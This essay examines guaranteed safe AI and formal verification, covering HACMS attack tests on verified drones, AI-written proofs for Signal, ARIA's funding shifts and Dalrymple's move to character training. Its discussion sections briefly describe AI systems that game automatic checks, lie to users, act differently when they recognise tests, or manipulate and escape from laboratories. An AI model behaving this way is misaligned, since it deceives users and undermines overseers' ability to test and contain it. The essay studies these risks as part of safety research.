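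His win should change few minds, because a result is evidence only to the extent that the two sides expected different things. Suppose there was an 80% chance that nobody would produce such a lock by the deadline if the advocates are right, and a 99% chance if the critics are right. Someone who was evenly split between them should now be about 55% confident in the critics. If the chance that a lock would appear and survive was 10% on the advocates' view and 0.5% on the critics', a win for Goldhaber would have made the same person about 95% confident in the advocates.

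Even that confidence would apply only to simple machines. To make a lock that experts could not defeat, a designer would have to model its metal parts, wear and manufacturing tolerances better than anyone has so far. But a lock has a few rigid parts and one job, so success would be little evidence that anyone could model a pathogen or a conversation.

### What became of the two project lists

Tegmark and Omohundro ended their 2023 paper with 13 challenges and also named easier targets, such as secure messaging and blockchains. The 2024 list overlaps with theirs but covers more physical engineering.

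The software projects have gone furthest. The verified xv6 operating system showed that AI agents can now write most of a large proof. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* announces the release of verified code and proofs for two cryptographic standards, one of them designed to withstand quantum computers. The Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* reports that a team there is verifying the cryptography Ethereum would use to combine many quantum-resistant signatures into one. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, describes CSLib, a library meant to give new verification projects a common foundation.

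Most work on verifying hardware has been on digital designs. Alcides Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company Harmonic is using its AI agent to verify hardware as well as software, and that another company, SF-Tensor, is writing a formal description of the low-level language for Nvidia's graphics chips. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted a framework that would also cover locks, motors and DNA synthesisers.

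Hatfield-Dodds had also offered to bet against the 2024 proposal for a library of machine-learning methods with proven bounds. He expected trouble from graphics chips, which can give slightly different results each time they run the same calculation. Omohundro answered that a proof needs only a range that contains every possible result. In large networks, however, such ranges soon become too wide to be useful. Another commenter said that an attacker who controlled the order in which the chips added numbers could probably steer the model into dangerous behaviour, in which case no proof could rule that behaviour out.

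| Project | List | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automate formal verification | 2023 | Works for much ordinary software, with people directing the AI and checking specifications |
| Build benchmarks for verification | 2023 | Several exist, and AI has solved every task in one widely used subset |
| Verify cryptography, messaging and blockchains | Both | Important components have proofs, but whole products do not |
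| Build a shared library of specifications | 2024 | Started |
| Turn neural networks into readable, verified programs | 2023 | Done for toy networks such as the binary adder |
| Prove bounds for machine learning | Both | Done for small networks, or for one prompt at a time |
| Build hardware with proofs | Both | Done for some chip designs, but not for tamper detection or sensors |
| Make AI chips that provably work only in permitted places, or only while a regulator keeps sending them tokens | 2023 | No proven version publicly known |
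| Formalise mechanical engineering, and build the lock | 2024 | No public result |
| Create provable rules for governance | 2023 | Mostly proposals, and the 2026 accord between AI companies requires no proofs |

Engineers have made the most progress where they can describe the object exactly, and the least where they would have to model the physical world. Dickson's critique predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the physical projects are impossible, because hardly anyone has tried them. Goldhaber and Omohundro had themselves advised preparing for better AI tools rather than putting great effort into building systems with the tools of 2024.

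They also made forecasts that we can now check. They reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years, and AI has since done at least that. In their hopeful scenario, groups would use such a model from 2025 to replace the world's code with proven versions, and software vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. But in October 2026 Anthropic still described most software as riddled with bugs that AI can easily find and exploit. One commenter in 2024 had expected this kind of delay, and worried less about a shortage of AI labour than about the difficulty of changing programmers' habits and replacing physical infrastructure.

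### Verified vehicles under attack

The best demonstration of a verified machine under attack predates this debate. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formal methods could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes tests on a small open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. Kathleen Fisher led the programme, so this is an insider's account, but a separate team of professional attackers carried out the tests.

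The attackers first spent six weeks on the original vehicles, with access to all the documents and source code. They found serious weaknesses in every one. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, order it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the craft themselves.

Researchers then replaced the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code and proved three properties of the system:

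- An attacker cannot exploit errors in how the software handles memory, the source of many common attacks.
- The quadcopter ignores every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually takes effect at the motor controller.

None of this guarantees that the operator's messages will arrive, because somebody could jam the radio. The attackers had another six weeks, again with the source code, and could not break in.

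The next round was much harder on the defenders. They added a second computer, which ran unverified camera software on ordinary Linux as well as the code that communicated with the ground, and used seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, to keep the two apart. The attackers began with full administrator rights on the Linux side. They destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but they couldn't get out of the Linux side or disturb the flight. Boeing's helicopter went through similar tests, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling with the new code.

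In the last round, the researchers added a verified geofence, a monitor that keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area. Hostile software could not make the helicopter leave that area, whether a disloyal mechanic loaded it or it came preinstalled on a camera.

This is good evidence for advocates. The attackers knew everything about the design and controlled a component inside the machine, much as a hostile AI would behind a gatekeeper. The defenders also had to verify only the parts of the software that kept the rest contained. But they could cut off the camera software because the flight did not depend on it, whereas a gatekeeper has to let an AI's useful answers through.

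The HACMS rules also excluded most of the model gap. Attackers could not touch the vehicles during the main security tests, and everyone assumed the hardware worked correctly. The proofs covered software and messages, and none showed that the quadcopter would stay in the air in a strong wind. The attackers were also human and had only six weeks. Because the quadcopter's code is public, somebody could now repeat the experiment with the strongest AI models as attackers, which would be inexpensive and informative.

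### A messaging protocol and a firewall

In November 2025 Tegmark said that his project to verify the encrypted messaging service Signal would produce "the first ever formally verified messaging app". The project became Signal Shot, a joint effort by Signal, Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO. They announced it on 21 April 2026, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*. *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification* (Tegmark 2026) set out the plan that month. The team would verify the abstract protocols and the individual functions separately, then connect the two, and then verify how sessions and protocols work together. People would write the specifications, and AI agents could write the proofs.

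The verification company Cryspen had proved some properties of the core of one new Signal component, but Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* says that verifying the full codebase was "still some distance away".

Google DeepMind then got much of the way in about four weeks. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the compiled code of libsignal, Signal's main library. Readers have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. Among other things, the agents proved that somebody who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secret again after an attacker loses access. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, these are the first proofs that connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used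 cryptographic protocol.

The proofs cover only part of the app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that they apply to a program built to run the code for one-to-one messaging, not to all of libsignal. VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) adds that they leave out group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from things like timing. Tegmark's verified messaging app therefore does not exist yet, though it is much closer than it was in April.

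The agents found no new flaws in the parts they covered. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report saying that they also correctly identified known flaws in older versions they were given. This is some of the objective evidence that De Millo and colleagues asked verifiers for in 1979. This evidence would be stronger if nobody had published the flaws beforehand, since the agents may have read about them.

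*Message Injection Attacks Against Signal* (Truong, Terzo and Paterson, 2026) presents two practical attacks that break Signal's guarantee of message integrity. Both exploit poorly documented features that earlier formal analyses had missed. Paterson helped break SSH in much the same way in 2009.

It can be hard to agree whether such a failure counts against a proof. In February 2026, the security company Symbolic Software announced five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). CE Labs answered that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code itself. Both statements can be true if the flaws were in unverified parts of the same libraries, but a customer who bought "verified" software would probably side with Symbolic Software.

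Dalrymple has proposed a demonstration closer to physical infrastructure. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA, he said his leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for connections between two points over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to make these connections over dedicated wires, but now often use the internet, which exposes them to attack. He chose this kind of target partly because results come faster in computing, and he cited HACMS as evidence that verified software can be meaningfully secure. Nobody has announced a finished firewall, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists the programme's funding as open.

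A working firewall would be useful but would do little to settle the dispute, because the critics' doubts are about the grid behind it and the people who depend on that grid, not about the software.

### Observations that would move the dispute

The most informative result would be a guarantee for a system that contains a large AI model. To count, the guarantee should rule out a specific physical harm, hold even if the model is hostile, and still let the system do useful work. A proof that a robot is safe while switched off would fail the last condition. The shielded controller roughly meets all three conditions, but only in a seven-by-seven grid world.

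The strongest evidence for the critics would be serious harm from a system with a valid proof. If an audited world model had left out something that mattered, the harm would count heavily against the whole approach. If the owner had ignored a stated condition, such as replacing the brake pads, it would count mainly against relying on people to maintain the conditions. Developers should therefore publish a proof's assumptions before they use the system, so that nobody can add one after an accident.

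If training kept more capable models well behaved, proof would no longer look like the only path to safety, even if it remained feasible. Evidence of good behaviour can never be complete, though, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A disaster caused by a trained model would show that something better was needed, but not that proofs could provide it.

The dates in the table are rough estimates.

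| Observation | Which side it favours | How strongly | When people could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest AI models fail to break into the HACMS quadcopter's software | Advocates | Weakly, because critics also expect proofs to work for software | Within months |
| A verified firewall protects working infrastructure for a year | Advocates | Weakly, for the same reason | About 2028 |
| A verified lock or similar device survives a year of open attack | Advocates | Strongly for simple machines, weakly for general AI | 2028, if someone starts soon |
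| A useful system containing a large, possibly hostile model has a proven limit on physical harm | Advocates | Very strongly, and more so if the limit survives open attack | 2028 at the earliest, since Dalrymple expects useful modelling tools at the end of 2027 |
| The modelling tools arrive, but nobody can build an audited model of even one power grid | Critics | Strongly | About 2031 |
| A system with a valid proof causes serious harm because its audited world model was wrong | Critics | Very strongly if the same kind of error keeps recurring, otherwise strongly | Any time after such systems come into use |
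| A verified system causes harm that its specification did not forbid | Critics | Moderately, because cryptographers have already seen this happen and repaired the definitions | Any time |
| Alignment by training continues to hold in much more capable models | Critics of the claim that proof is the only path | Moderately, and more with each generation | Gradually, with no final date |
| A trained model that passed its tests causes a disaster | Advocates, on the need for guarantees | Strongly on the need, but not at all on whether guarantees are feasible | Any time |

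## What the research is worth if full guarantees never come

Most of the evidence that could settle this dispute is years away, but funders have to decide now how much to spend on guarantees. They could instead fund alignment by training, which tries to give a model good aims; interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside it; or better evaluations. ARIA, the largest funder of guaranteed safe AI, has already changed its mind about what to fund.

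### How ARIA changed its plan

ARIA published its first thesis for the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. ARIA wanted to show that the most capable AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

The plan had three strands. In the first, researchers would develop languages and software for world models and proofs. In the second, a non-profit would get £18 million to develop AI that could use those tools, according to ARIA. In the third, other teams would then build products for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that the third strand had nine teams across the UK by April 2025.

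The £18 million strand ended first. In an interview with ARIA in November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop, and they did, with the money going to the tools instead.

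ARIA next changed the products strand, cancelling the second round of projects in physical industries and moving the strand to cybersecurity. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way than a general chatbot to give customers access to powerful AI. That would have been attractive if developers had kept their riskiest models from the public, but customers who can already use a powerful model directly have little reason to go through a gatekeeper. ARIA concluded that developers were not going to hold those models back.

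In May 2026, with Ammann now in charge, ARIA published a new thesis. It described agreement on gatekeepers as less likely and made society's resilience to attacks and accidents the main goal. These changes happened because AI was improving faster than ARIA had expected and the politics looked worse, not because a proof had failed.

The new cybersecurity call is worth £20 million, about a third of the programme's budget. ARIA plans to pay three to six "Blue Teams" between £2.5 million and £3.5 million each to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate "Red Team" will get £2 million to £3 million to attack what they build. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

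1. For six weeks, each Blue Team builds and verifies a component against a stated specification and a stated kind of attacker.
2. For one week, the Red Team tries to break it.
3. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the results and chooses its next target.

ARIA expects each Blue Team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. That is far more than the AI subscriptions behind the xv6 proof cost, so ARIA evidently hopes for much larger systems.

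Blue Teams can still apply. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives 31 October 2026 as the latest cut-off date. ARIA says it will announce the successful teams from the first round in the coming months. The programme ends in late 2027, so these teams have little more than a year to produce something people can use.

### The value of a long shot

A funder who thinks full guarantees are unlikely may still have good reason to pay for the research. Let p be the chance that it delivers full guarantees for general AI, S the value if it does, and B the value of the by-products if it doesn't. Then

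expected value = p × S + (1 − p) × B

Suppose the chance of full success (p) is 2%, the value of full success (S) is 100 units, and the value of the by-products if full success never comes (B) is 5 units. Full success then contributes 2 units of expected value and the by-products contribute 0.98 × 5, or 4.9, for a total of 6.9. The by-products supply 71% of the expected value, even though they are worth only a twentieth as much as full success. With these values of S and B, they supply more than half unless the chance of full success is above about 5%.

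With these invented numbers, someone who thinks the chance of success is zero would still value the work at 5, so an argument about whether guarantees are possible may not settle whether to fund it.

The funder should count only by-products that would not exist otherwise, however. The next table varies that share.

| Share of the by-products that depends on the funder | Value from full success | Value from by-products | Total |
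|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.96 | 3.96 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.49 | 2.49 |

The total then has to exceed what the same money would achieve elsewhere. If interpretability research would produce 4 units, research on guarantees is the better choice in the top row, about equal in the middle row and clearly worse in the bottom row.

ARIA used this reasoning when it cancelled the £18 million strand. It still wanted AI that was good at proofs, but no longer thought it had to fund the work itself. The same test is worth applying to the remaining research.

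### Secure software

ARIA estimates that cyberattacks cost the world several trillion pounds a year. It attributes 30% to 40% of this to attacks that work purely by exploiting code, without deceiving a person or compromising a supplier. A robust defence against those attacks would therefore be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. At that rate, the £20 million funding call would pay for itself if it brought a complete solution forward by 11 minutes.

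Nobody expects one funding call to lead to a complete solution, and the trillion figure leaves out the cost of replacing the world's software. But even a very small contribution to a solution could justify the money.

Ammann argues that proofs help defenders more than AI that finds and fixes bugs. Attackers can use a bug-finding AI just as well, so it may leave defenders no better off. A proof rules out a whole class of bugs, so an attacker with the same AI gains nothing by searching for them.

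But companies and academics are already doing much of this. Google DeepMind verified parts of Signal's code, Microsoft verified cryptography, and two academics verified xv6 with ordinary Claude subscriptions. Well-known software will probably get its proofs whether or not ARIA pays for them.

Public money matters more where no company can keep the benefit. A small waterworks can't hire a verification team, and volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that everyone else relies on. Processors are another example. According to ARIA, manufacturers typically describe a processor's behavior in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and ambiguities come to light when two versions of the processor behave differently. A company that paid for a precise, formal description would help its competitors as much as itself.

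Commenting on Ammann's defence of guaranteed safe AI, Hatfield-Dodds objected that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda". He later clarified that it can be part of such an agenda, but stood by his complaint that advocates switch between modest and sweeping claims.

Another commenter replied that a well-behaved AI might not protect anyone if a hostile state could steal a copy and use it for its own purposes. Security also matters to researchers who want to contain an AI they don't trust. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple adds that most of the ways a rogue AI could attack at present are through computers, and that people can in principle defend against cyberattacks completely.

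These are good reasons to count secure software as a safety benefit, but the benefit is limited. Secure software doesn't change an AI's aims or prevent it from persuading people or designing a pathogen. ARIA's definition of a purely digital attack also excludes badly configured systems. If a laboratory's staff connected a test environment to the internet by mistake, a proof about the software inside it would not help.

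### Models that people can audit

A world model too rough to support a guarantee can still help people plan. One team in the programme, led by the start-up HASH, works on the supply of medicines. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of supply chains. ARIA looks for applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

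A drug company might pay for a model of its own supply chain, but it would probably keep it private. No single company has much reason to model an epidemic, or to develop a common language so that a hospital's model can connect to a manufacturer's. The funder would therefore probably have to cover a larger share of the cost here than for secure software.

This makes ARIA's choice look odd. It has cancelled the next round of physical applications, which few others were going to fund, and moved into cybersecurity, where some of the world's richest companies are already working. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI may change society soon, so the programme needs the faster results that computing offers. That is a good argument for starting with software. ARIA still funds the modelling languages and may open another call for applications in 2027. But if it doesn't, the programme will have dropped much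 of what made it different from industry's work.

### Proofs that AI systems exchange

ARIA is also funding Kolm, an early-stage shared database of proofs that its developers want to connect to Lean. ARIA wants AI agents to be able to add work to such a database only with a valid proof. Thousands of agents could then build on one another's results without trusting one another.

Suppose a design depends on 100 contributions, and each has a 1% chance of containing a mistake. If nobody checks them, the chance that all 100 are correct is 37%. Checking every proof with a sound checker would keep out invalid proofs, but a wrong definition could still get in, and every later proof that used it would inherit the mistake.

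Dalrymple hopes aligned AI systems will form a defensive coalition, which would rely on proofs like these. He told The Cognitive Revolution that "every good AI is good in the same way," while each rogue AI goes wrong in its own way, so he expects the good ones to form the stronger alliance.

However, rogue systems could use the same tools. If good systems share their aims, they already have some reason to trust each other. Rogue systems with conflicting aims have much less, so they may gain more from a way of checking each other's work. The database is still useful for large engineering projects, but it doesn't obviously favour good systems over rogue ones. AI companies also run large teams of agents, and may well build something similar for their own use.

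### Three ways to rank the work

If proof is the only path to controllable AGI, as Tegmark and Omohundro claim, then research on proofs deserves all the funding even at a 2% chance of success. But someone who believed this should be even more eager to stop the development of AGI, since the research would have a 98% chance of failing. Proofs would also no longer deserve all the funding if other methods had a reasonable chance of working, which the argument from Gödel's theorem does not rule out.

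Ammann defends an "anytime" portfolio, a mix of research that gives people the best available protection whenever they turn out to need it. Within that mix, guaranteed safe AI is for systems that cannot yet discover new physics but may be too dangerous for people to deal with directly, because they could manipulate users, copy themselves out of a laboratory or improve themselves. Ammann thinks present methods are probably inadequate for such systems. In early 2025, she believed that the leading companies had no concrete plans for them beyond working something out in time or pausing.

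This is a better argument than Tegmark and Omohundro's because it doesn't require every other method to fail. But it doesn't establish how large each part of the portfolio should be, and almost any line of research can be justified as some part of a portfolio.

Hatfield-Dodds supports using formal tools alongside current practice, but in early 2025 he called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware", meaning software that a company announces but never delivers. A defender thought this was unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several researchers had deliberately chosen to work on concepts first and wait for AI to make the proofs easier to produce.

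Waiting was a good strategy for software, as xv6 and Signal showed, but Hatfield-Dodds still has no demonstration for machines that act in the physical world. His position has held up best of the three. He supports funding the work and asking for results, without claiming that it replaces other safety research.

### Why Dalrymple turned to character

Dalrymple devised the plan to put untrusted AI in a container and release only what it could prove. In 2026 he moved to the plan of giving AI a good character. He discusses his reasons with Vals, a pseudonymous board member of the French Centre for AI Safety, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue from that January in which he appears as davidad.

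A language model starts by learning to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and Dalrymple thinks it picks up a fairly good idea of what it means to be good or wise along the way. He had worried about programs like AlphaZero, which mastered board games by playing against itself and learned nothing about being good or wise.

Developers then train the model further, and he thinks the method they use matters a great deal. He favours having an AI grade answers against a written description of good character, such as the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. As the model improves, so does its grading, and he expects the process to converge on good values. He believes the opposite approach, rewarding any answer that passes an automatic check, teaches a model to cheat, and according to The Cognitive Revolution he blames this approach for the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model. He also argues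 that companies have a commercial reason to correct such mistakes, because customers don't want a model that lies to them.

Part of his evidence is his own experience of questioning each new model since GPT-2 to see whether it was becoming wise. For years he thought none was. The first models he thought were becoming wise were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025.

This change of view makes full guarantees worth much less to him. If a perfect method was worth 100 units when he put the risk of disaster at 70%, it is worth about 7 at most now that he puts the risk below 5%. With a 2% chance of success, the expected value of pursuing it falls from 2 units to about 0.14 at most. The research's by-products keep more of their value, because he still expects rogue AI and wants society to be able to withstand it.

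He has not given up on formal verification. When Vals asked how to reduce the remaining risk, he first listed tools that would let large numbers of AI agents build verified hardware and software. He also argued against pausing AI now, saying that openly available models are already close to being dangerous and that people need well-behaved AI to rewrite all critical software before the attacks come.

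He also expects more of the money to come from organisations close to the AI industry, and thinks it should, because otherwise taxpayers pay for the harm the industry causes. This is a striking view from someone then running a publicly funded programme. It is fair in principle, but companies are unlikely to pay for by-products that benefit everyone equally.

### Doubts about the new plan

Vals objected that many users reported that Claude Opus 4.5 regularly lied to or misled them, even though Dalrymple considered it close to having good values. Vals added that a model that seems to be developing good values may stop doing so when it meets something unlike its training, and doubted that one person's impressions were a good enough reason to pass up a pause. A commenter on the dialogue called the underlying theory "a promissory note" because Dalrymple had not yet supplied the details that would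 let others share his optimism.

Dalrymple concedes part of this. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his evidence is too personal to pass on, and he advises people to question the models themselves. But questioning a model can't show whether it has learned something real about goodness or has become very good at producing answers that thoughtful people approve of. The episode's introduction, which the host had Claude Fable 5 draft, makes this point about that model.

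He also considers Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction, though he thinks Fable 5 is back on track. If he is right, a leading developer got worse at giving its models good character twice in a row, so good character does not come automatically with better models.

His 5% also depends on what he counts as a disaster. He thinks biological humans are certain to lose influence gradually to AI, and he doesn't regard that as necessarily bad. In the January dialogue he said that keeping the future under recognisably human control should not be a goal. Many advocates of provable safety want guarantees so that people stay in control. They would put the chance of failure much higher, even if they agreed with him about how AI will behave.

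### The case for neglected bets

Geoffrey Irving disagrees with Dalrymple about how far people can trust the behaviour of today's models. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, and co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that studies how to align superintelligence. According to Tom Reed, who interviewed him for a podcast in June 2026, Irving thinks the companies' plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

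Those plans combine training for good character, close monitoring, and having models help supervise themselves as they become stronger. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving says all the evidence for the plans comes from models that are still worse than people in many ways. He expects an abrupt change once models pass human ability and their supervisors can no longer follow what they do.

Irving gives an example from his time at DeepMind. The team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, and it did fairly well. After they taught it to write poetry, its factual answers were still acceptable, but it would also write horribly racist poems. Irving accepts that better models generalise better, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on this as much as the companies do.

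In an experiment run by Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, pairs of people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who hadn't seen it. Dishonest debaters found they could win by making a long, complicated argument with a mistake that neither side could locate, because the honest debater could say only that something was wrong. Companies that hope to supervise strong models by having them criticise each other face the same problem, and Irving knows of no good solution.

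Formal proof does solve this problem for any question that people can state precisely, because a proof checker rejects a long argument at the first invalid step, even if no person could have found that step. This is a good reason for the two kinds of research to cooperate. But formal proof doesn't help with the questions that supervisors most need to judge, such as whether a business plan is honest, because nobody can state those in Lean.

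Irving wants researchers to write a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligence and ask whether a given method of supervision would still work on it, rather than prove things about an AI's outputs. He says no method in use today is certain to pass. A proof that a method fails would also be valuable, because companies would know what to abandon and governments might have a reason to slow down.

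He thinks companies neglect this kind of theory because tinkering has worked so well for them. He also argues that safety researchers at the companies have reached diminishing returns, so many of them would do more good in government or at a non-profit. Similarly, companies already spend heavily on character training and monitoring, so an outside funder can often achieve more elsewhere.

That helps the case for guaranteed safe AI, but also for Resolution's work. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has promised Resolution up to $160 million, considerably more than the budget of ARIA's whole programme. So provable safety is no longer the only well-funded alternative to what the companies do, and it has to compete with other theoretical work as well as with training.

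### Costs beyond the money

The research could do harm if it fails, because people who trust a proof too much may be less safe than people who never had one. The calculation so far assumes no such harm.

Suppose a waterworks faces ten serious attacks in a decade. Four exploit only its code, and six begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee. Its security staff stop nine attacks in ten, so on average one succeeds. Verified software that blocks the first four would reduce that average to 0.6. But if the managers then dismiss the security staff because the software is "proved secure", all six of the other attacks succeed. The waterworks would suffer six times as many successful attacks as before it installed the software, an example of De Millo and colleagues' Titanic effect.

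ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete or leave out real ways of attacking, and that assumptions in the trusted base may fail in use. It therefore funds an independent Red Team and won't let one organisation serve as both Red Team and Blue Team. The Red Team can watch the Blue Teams' work throughout, but it has only one week per cycle to attack up to six systems, whereas the HACMS attackers had six weeks. If the attackers keep running out of time, ARIA should give them more, even if that means fewer verified components.

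Diverted talent is probably a smaller problem. ARIA has given much of its theory funding to specialists in category theory, probability and the mathematics of programming languages. Few of them would otherwise be studying the insides of neural networks. The loss is greater when the person diverted is one of the few who understand both formal methods and AI safety well enough to lead either kind of work.

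The research may also make AI more capable. Dalrymple told ARIA in 2025 that it would release its tools openly, and that AI companies could use them to train the next generation of models to prove things. He expected a proof checker to be much harder to cheat than ordinary tests. Since then people have found the flaws in Lean, and he now thinks that rewarding models through automatic checks is one cause of their dishonesty. In the January dialogue with Vals he suggested combining such checks with grading by an AI, but nobody has shown that this removes the problem. ARIA can't prevent companies from training models this way, but it could test how its tools affect a model's honesty before recommending them for training.

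Given all this, a funder should give the work a steady minority of its safety budget, mainly for shared descriptions of processors, equipment and supply chains, and for independent attacks on whatever the teams verify. Research on whether good behaviour will last in stronger models should get at least as much. ARIA's programme also depends on whether good behaviour lasts. It lists among its open questions whether it can assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030, because the less people can rely on AI agents, the less those agents can help with the models and proofs.
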